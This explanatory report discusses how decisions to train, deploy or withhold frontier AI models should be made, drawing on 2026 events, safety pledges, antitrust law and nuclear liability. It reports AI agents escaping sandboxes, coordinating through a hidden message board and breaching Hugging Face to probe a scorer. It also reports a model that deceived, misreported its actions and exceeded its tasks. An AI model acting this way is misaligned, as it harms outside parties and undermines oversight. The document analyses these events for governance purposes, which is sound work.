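# Who should decide which AI systems are allowed to exist: markets, governments or an international body

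## What it means to decide which AI systems may exist

A company that builds artificial intelligence has to decide, often several times a year, whether to train a new system, let its own staff use it and sell it. Few outsiders care how companies make such decisions about most software, but they do care about frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their time, because the skills that help a model repair code also help it break into computers. Developers, legislators and researchers disagree about whether these decisions should be made by the market, national governments or an international body that does not exist yet.

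In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own tests went badly. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

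Seven weeks later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model meets OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the company's safety documentation, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Both times, OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided whether to release the model. Both decisions may have been right, but people outside the company had little means of checking either.

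### Four points at which someone can stop a system

A decision point is a stage at which someone can still stop a system. An AI model passes through four of them: training, use inside the company, release, and withdrawal after release.

During training, computers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Preventing training is the most thorough option, since nobody can misuse or steal a model that doesn't exist, but it also relies on the most guesswork because developers can't test the model first. Problems can also start during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts in steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line) got round a block on internet access in the middle of a training run and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted the company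 after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

A company can also use a finished model internally without ever selling it, and a law that applied only from the point of sale would not cover that model. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an unreleased system called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

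That gap may widen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, or not training them at all. She relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, so the article is better evidence of the mood among staff than of what the models can do. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted the same day that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said.

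A developer can release a model to some users before others, or release only some of its capabilities. When Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, it gave access to just over 40 organisations, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI planned a broad release for its first Astra model but initially kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for trusted testers. By this stage the developer knows a good deal about its model, but it also has a great deal of money at stake in the decision. Both companies were preparing stock-market listings at the time, as Axios noted in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). One firm's restraint also doesn't bind the others, and Anthropic expected competitors to release models of similar power within six to eighteen months.

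An AI system can be withdrawn only while someone controls access to it. A company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access can cut that access off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, and anyone can then download, run and alter them. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model doesn't remove those copies, so the last chance to stop it is before publication.

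The earlier an authority decides whether to allow a model, the more power it has and the less it knows. Before training, it can stop the model from being built but knows very little about what the model would do. Once thousands of people have the weights, anyone can find out what the model does, but nobody can recall it. Deciding after the developer has tested the model seems a sensible compromise, but it means the model has to run before the authority has decided whether to allow it.

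### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They did so during a test, and no human had instructed them to. The main accounts, all published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report from the company, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

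The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that protect its commercial products, to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on these began leaving one another notes in a software store that all the sandboxes shared, and they used the same store to reach the internet.

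By METR's count, about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows that many already had the flag but assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

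Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only on 20 July, when it connected the intrusion to suspicious activity it had noticed on its own network the day before.

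The model behind most of this was a research prototype "not intended for release". No rule about releases, however strict, would have covered it.

People had chances to stop the agents. The first note on an earlier message board dates from 12 May, during a training run, and later that month a team at OpenAI saw such activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the store. Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, took the store offline, repaired it, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders overseeing the repair did not realize that a message board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs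 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the episode as a failure to act on several warnings.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests. The estimate deserves some caution because the company made it about its own product after the event, but it suggests that the means of stopping the agents existed and nobody had applied them to an internal test. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training and wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

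### Three holders of the decision

In July 2026 the decision belonged to a company, and in practice to a few employees on call. This is normal in a market, where the developer decides, and customers, investors, insurers and courts make some of its choices more expensive than others. "Markets" here covers the developers' own policies, liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused), insurance, and paid auditors.

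Very few companies are involved. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the six AI firms whose heads signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. The list includes no Chinese companies, so it doesn't cover every frontier developer, but it gives the scale. A government could keep a close watch on so few firms, though firms of that size can also put a good deal of pressure on a government.

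A national government can make the decision by requiring a licence, without which the activity is illegal, or by ordering a company to stop. Its power normally ends at the border, except where it can impose conditions on trade. States would set up an international body by treaty, and its rules would bind its members. Its power would depend on whether those members gave it inspectors and a way to act on what the inspectors found.

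Real arrangements mix the three. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that only a small group of partners would get the model at first, according to The Information. OpenAI formally made the decision, but it is hard to say how free it was to refuse.

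Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. With OpenAI's standard safeguards off, the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A public authority in one country therefore knew some of what the model could do, while a private company in another country released it. A state can also license private auditors, in which case officials choose who is fit to check a developer, a private firm does the checking, and the developer may pay for it.

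### How the decision goes wrong

The usual argument against leaving the decision to companies is that they create externalities, meaning harm to people outside the transaction. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn about its own models, and Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had its servers broken into. A developer that counts only its own losses will run too many such tests with too little protection. Defenders of markets can answer that lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost reputation make the developer bear part of the loss. The size of that part is an empirical question, but it probably shrinks as the possible harm exceeds what any company could pay.

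Giving the decision to a public authority also risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because an inspector who depends on a company for data, or hopes to work there one day, has a reason to be lenient.

METR's investigation shows how relying on a company for access can influence even honest investigators, though METR is not a regulator. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. Three investigators spent six days on the premises. OpenAI set the dates in scope, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted, and could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies. In a footnote, METR says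 it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future and that this worry affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. A government inspector who relied on the same companies for access would feel similar pressure.

Whoever decides can also make two opposite mistakes. A false approval lets through a dangerous product or, in this setting, a dangerous test. The advice of 27 June to let the run continue was a false approval. A false refusal blocks or delays a safe product. Suppose an authority holds back for a year a model that would have found the weak points in hospital software, and criminals find them first. Few people will trace the hospitals' losses to the refusal. Officials therefore tend to fear false approvals, which end in hearings and headlines, while a company with a product to sell loses money every week it is delayed.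 A stricter standard leads to fewer false approvals but more false refusals. Better knowledge can reduce both, so it matters a great deal who gets to see the evidence.

### Who bears the risk, and who corrects the decider

A decision can be correct and still lack legitimacy, meaning that the people it affects have no good reason to accept the decider's right to make it. Rai mentions that one of OpenAI's experimental models gained access to an Australian health system's database. Australian patients do not vote in American elections or sit on OpenAI's board. Moving the decision from the company to the US government would give Americans a say, but the patients would still have none. An international body could represent them, though only very indirectly, through their government.

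Even voters in the right country may wait a long time for legislation. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, yet the Associated Press reported in early December that Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas should become law.

Legitimacy also depends on whether anyone can correct the decider. After the breach, METR urged companies to log such incidents and have the worst investigated, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to work with some of its internal resources. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply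 because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Publication can embarrass a company into changing course, but it is a weaker kind of correction than the power to overturn a decision.

Reactors, medicines, aircraft and weapons differ from AI models in most respects, but someone has to allow or forbid them too, and the same questions apply to each:

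- Who decides, in practice as well as on paper?
- At what point: before the thing exists, while only its maker uses it, at release, or after something has gone wrong?
- With what knowledge, and does that knowledge come from anyone other than the developer?
- With what power to stop: a request, a fine, a ban, or a hand on the switch?
- Whom does the decision reach, and do those people have any say in it?
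- Who corrects the decider, and can they do it before the harm is done?

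## Companies policing themselves: safety pledges and the White House accord of 2026

The largest developers have tried to limit their own discretion by publishing safety policies that set out in advance when they would hold a model back. In September 2026 six companies also made a joint promise at the White House. Companies can break or rewrite both kinds of promise, so their effect depends largely on what would make a company keep its word when doing so becomes expensive.

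### How a safety policy works

A safety policy usually has four parts. The company defines a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. It sets a test for whether a model has crossed the threshold. It lists the safeguards such a model requires, for instance filters that block certain requests or tighter security around the model's parameters. And it promises to pause training or delay the release until those safeguards exist.

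Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out additional safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's similar document, the Preparedness Framework, contains the Critical threshold that GPT-6.2 Astra met.

Such a policy helps because the company chooses its standard before it knows how much money a particular refusal would cost. A manager who wants to release a system on Friday then has to show that the safeguards exist, whereas without the policy, winning an argument in a meeting might have been enough. But the company still applies the policy to itself and can amend it whenever it likes.

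In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The thresholds and tests matter much less without the promise to stop, because they only produce information.

### The pauses of 2026

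OpenAI nevertheless stopped work twice within a few weeks. According to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), after the Hugging Face breach it suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after the agent got round the internet block, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). News that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came days later.

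These decisions are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop at short notice, and that it will sometimes do so without being ordered to. One company withheld its next flagship while preparing a stock-market listing, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always win. The decisions are much weaker evidence that developers will stop when they should. Both of OpenAI's pauses came only after agents had escaped, and OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when to start again. The public also hears only about the pauses that companies announce, and cannot count the times staff considered stopping a run but let it continue.

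Anthropic's delay in November looks more like precaution. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, which is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic still released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on CNBC. Outsiders don't know how much the delay cost Anthropic, so they can't tell how much commercial sacrifice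 it would accept.

### Why careful companies may still race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between developing carefully and developing fast. The payoffs below are invented and represent each company's profit minus its share of any harm. A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A is fast** | 10, 1 | 3, 3 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 10 by going fast and 8 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns 2 more by going fast, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and earn 3, although each would earn 8 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise between the two chief executives to be careful does not change these payoffs, so each company still gains by breaking it.

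Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds this logic in the industry's history. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead also quotes Anthropic's admission that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. Its February rewrite fits this logic. A developer with a long lead can be careful and stay ahead, while one in a close race risks ending up with the 1 if it is careful. But outsiders most need the protection when the race is close.

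If the pledge is enforced with a fine of 3 for going fast, a lone fast company earns 7, less than the 8 it would earn by being careful. If both companies go fast, each earns nothing, and either could earn 1 by being careful instead. Any fine above 2 is enough if it is certain, but if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 4. Better inspection can make up for a smaller penalty, but inspection with no penalty doesn't reduce the incentive to go fast unless exposure itself harms the company.

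Rewards can have the same effect as fines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that careful companies attract better recruits and that rivals then copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, the careful company would have to gain more than 2 points from recruits and customers. Amodei believes the effect is very strong, but his evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. He also concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

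A promise can also hold without outside enforcement if the companies expect to meet again. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast for good. A company that breaks the promise gains 2 points once and loses 5 (the difference between 8 and 3) in every later round. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. The later losses add up to 5*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 when *d* is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. This condition is not demanding, but if a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the company gains 2 points twice before the losses begin, and *d* has to be at least 0.53.

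However, a repeated game may be a poor model of this industry. A company that thinks AI will soon build better AI, and that a few months' lead could decide the race, has little reason to care about later rounds. The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else, so even two companies that both choose "careful" may take more risk than the rest of the world would accept.

### Amodei's proposal and the embedded evaluators

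On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way out of the race. He says two developments changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face breach. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, but he does not want training to halt.

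The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) finds the first step a more credible signal of intent because it binds the company making the promise, which must spend money and give up some confidentiality, whereas the other two also bind its competitors.

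The evaluators would check whether the company does what it claims, report incidents, and examine both the training and the finished models. In the two-company example, they raise the chance of catching a breach. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". In a letter published on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers wrote that, to be independent, evaluators must have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

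METR joined in October and covers its own costs. Six of its employees have desks, company laptops and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs approval to publish.

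These are better terms than outsiders used to get, but Anthropic still decides who comes in. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies' need to guard their intellectual property has partly weakened the promise of employee-like access. Some critics distrust METR itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that the funder Open Philanthropy has supported METR, and that a co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

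David Karpf, an academic who studies technology and politics, makes a more basic objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf argues that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator at Anthropic has no government penalty to call on and can only publish findings.

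Amodei seems to accept at least part of this. In his second essay, of 30 November, he asked Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the authorities block a model whose safeguards are no longer adequate for its capabilities. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic will try such a waiting period on its own, but for only 14 days. A first trial may well be shorter than the final rule. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect from the two-company example, since a law would delay Anthropic's rivals too.

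### When rivals agree to slow down

The second step of the plan could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds *per se*, without hearing the justification. The classic examples are agreements to fix prices and to limit output. If the leading AI developers agreed to stop developing and releasing models for six months, a court could easily see that as an agreement to limit output.

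Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. A scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, falls in between. It is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Monitoring, a duty to notify the others, and consequences for cheating would make a pause hold, but they are also the evidence a prosecutor would need to prove an unlawful agreement.

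Safety may not be a good enough defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to frontier AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on bystanders. But even if a company's lawyers expected to win, they would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Existing exemptions, including the one for joint research, give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

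Amodei therefore wants the government to grant what Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes as an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's demand for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would suit the companies already in front and could raise their prices, whatever their motives. A court would find it hard to separate these gains from any benefit to public safety. Felstead notes that a law ordering every developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid most of this difficulty, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Congress would then be making the decision, however, so the industry would no longer be regulating itself.

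### The White House accord, clause by clause

The six companies that met President Trump on 29 September signed a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

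The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four clauses. Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from the White House's statement.

| Clause | What each company promises | Dates set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
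| Responsible team | To empower staff who check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To appoint an independent committee of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

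The first clause is the most useful because it covers training, so it applies even to models that a company never sells. It would probably have covered the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face breach. It also goes further than the promises companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, which called for internal and external security testing before release (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Still, WBOI notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the new accord or had promised to.

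The accord provides for no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits, but the companies say they will meet to develop shared standards. The board committee may be independent of management, but its members are still directors of a business that loses money when it delays a product.

The accord has controls and checks but, unlike a full safety policy, no capability threshold and no promise to stop. A company could learn from the auditor it hired that its controls had failed, report this to the committee and keep training while it looked for a remedy. That may be why the accord raises fewer antitrust worries than a pause would, since no company has agreed to produce less. The accord also has no penalty for missing its deadlines. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force that Trump set up in October,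 has said the government must turn the commitments into action, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. The task force has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, so its deadline falls at about the same time as the accord's last one.

### Could the government punish a broken promise?

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the accord has more force than it appears to. The companies made their promises in public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices to punish a company that broke them. Privacy enforcement is a good precedent, because the FTC has long treated companies that ignore their own privacy policies as deceiving their customers. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching an earlier FTC order about its privacy practices.

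Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that told customers about an outside audit it had never commissioned would clearly risk enforcement. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce, because competent engineers could disagree about which controls qualify, and Cato itself asks who would decide. A company that has promised to "aim to" convene a committee has arguably kept its promise if it tried. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital choosing between two models might well care about audits, but the breach at Hugging Face did not result from relying on OpenAI's assurances. The ban on *unfair* practices seems to fit that kind of injury better, and it applies whether or not the company has promised anything.

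Even a strong case would come late, because after a first deception the FTC can usually obtain only an order to change course, with fines if the company disobeys. The agency must also choose to sue. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of Clayton's task force, according to Hindustan Times, which could make him better informed about the companies or more reluctant to take them to court. And since the law on deception punishes broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge openly in February, and it is hard to see how that deceived anyone about what it would do afterwards. Cato's claim is right about specific, checkable promises, but the accord contains few of those, and none that would oblige a company to stop.

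### The argument over self-regulation

One argument for letting companies police themselves is that they know their own systems. OpenAI's staff could stop a training run within hours because they had built the monitoring software and understood its output. A regulator would probably have needed longer. Cato also values flexibility, since companies can change their tests as models change and can pick a specialised auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audits should help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds the simplest version of this view. In remarks reported in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he said a company that isn't confident in its product's safety should not release it.

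The knowledge argument is weaker than it looks, though, because governments know things that companies don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons among the things no private company can replicate. A developer may know exactly what its model can do but very little about who is trying to misuse it. Speed is also a mixed advantage, since the people who can stop a run in hours can restart it just as quickly. And, as Cato admits, the accord does nothing about a new developer that never signed it.

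Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. She compares it with the oversight Meta began setting up for itself around 2018. She argues that those measures served mainly to keep the government away, and jury trials have since revealed that the company concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Her example shows that a company can run an elaborate system of self-governance while hiding what outsiders most need to know, though it doesn't prove that AI companies will do the same. Khan is also a little unfair to Amodei when she writes that he wants the companies to police themselves, since in September he also called for regulation of all US frontier developers. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is also concerned that developers' decisions should serve the public interest.

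Zvi quotes Amodei himself as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei and Khan also agree that AI companies are already subject to ordinary negligence law, which lets people sue a company whose carelessness has harmed them. Khan wants officials to enforce existing law at once, and Congress to add mandatory testing and independent supervision. Amodei wants new safety rules on top of liability, and does not think a company should escape a lawsuit just because it followed them.

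## Liability and insurance: the case of US nuclear power

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without any official telling it what to do. Suppose a $1 million safety system cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) falls from $3 million to $1 million, so a company that would have to pay for the accident saves $2 million by spending $1 million. A second $1 million system that cut the chance further, to 0.5 per cent, would save only $500,000, so the company would not buy it. An economist would agree with that choice, since the money could do more good elsewhere.

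Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A company that has to pay all of *L* will choose this level out of self-interest, so nobody has to inspect it.

### Shavell's four tests

A court acts after the harm, while a safety regulator can act before it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

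| Test | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk better than officials do | Officials understand it better |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for the worst harm it could cause | The harm could exceed everything it owns |
| Escaping suit | Victims can identify the culprit and sue | The harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | Checking everyone costs less than litigating the accidents |

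Most everyday accidents pass these tests for liability. A shopkeeper knows which step is loose, can usually pay for a customer's broken leg and is easy to find. An earlier version of the paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), concludes that activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because a regulator may misjudge the risk and a company may expect to escape paying for harm.

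### When a company cannot pay

The second test matters most for very large risks. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm falls by $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its price. But a company with $50 billion can't lose more than that. For this company the precaution is worth only 0.5 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, so it takes the risk rather than spend the $2 billion.

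Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

The legal standard somewhat changes the company's incentive to take the precaution. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. If a court would accept the $2 billion precaution as enough, a company that takes it owes nothing under negligence and saves 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is twice the saving under strict liability but still far less than the precaution costs. The company would need $200 billion at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile under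 negligence, and $400 billion under strict liability.

Compulsory insurance can, in theory, close the gap. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the company would save $5 billion by spending $2 billion. But this works only if the insurer can see whether the company took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the insurance protects even the company's own $50 billion, so the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that insurance requirements can shut out companies with few assets, including some that society would want to keep.

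### How the Price-Anderson Act insures reactors

Before the first large US nuclear plants opened, insurers would not take on the risk, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and utilities feared that one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required each plant to have as much private insurance as it could get, which was $60 million at the time. The government promised another $500 million.

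Congress has since moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes today's system as having two layers of cover and a ceiling on liability.

- **Primary cover.** The owner of each site must buy $500 million of liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors.)
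- **Retrospective premiums.** If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This raises about $15 billion, and a possible 5 per cent surcharge brings the two layers to about $16.3 billion.
- **The cap.** The industry owes nothing beyond that sum. Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more, and the act does not say where the money would come from.

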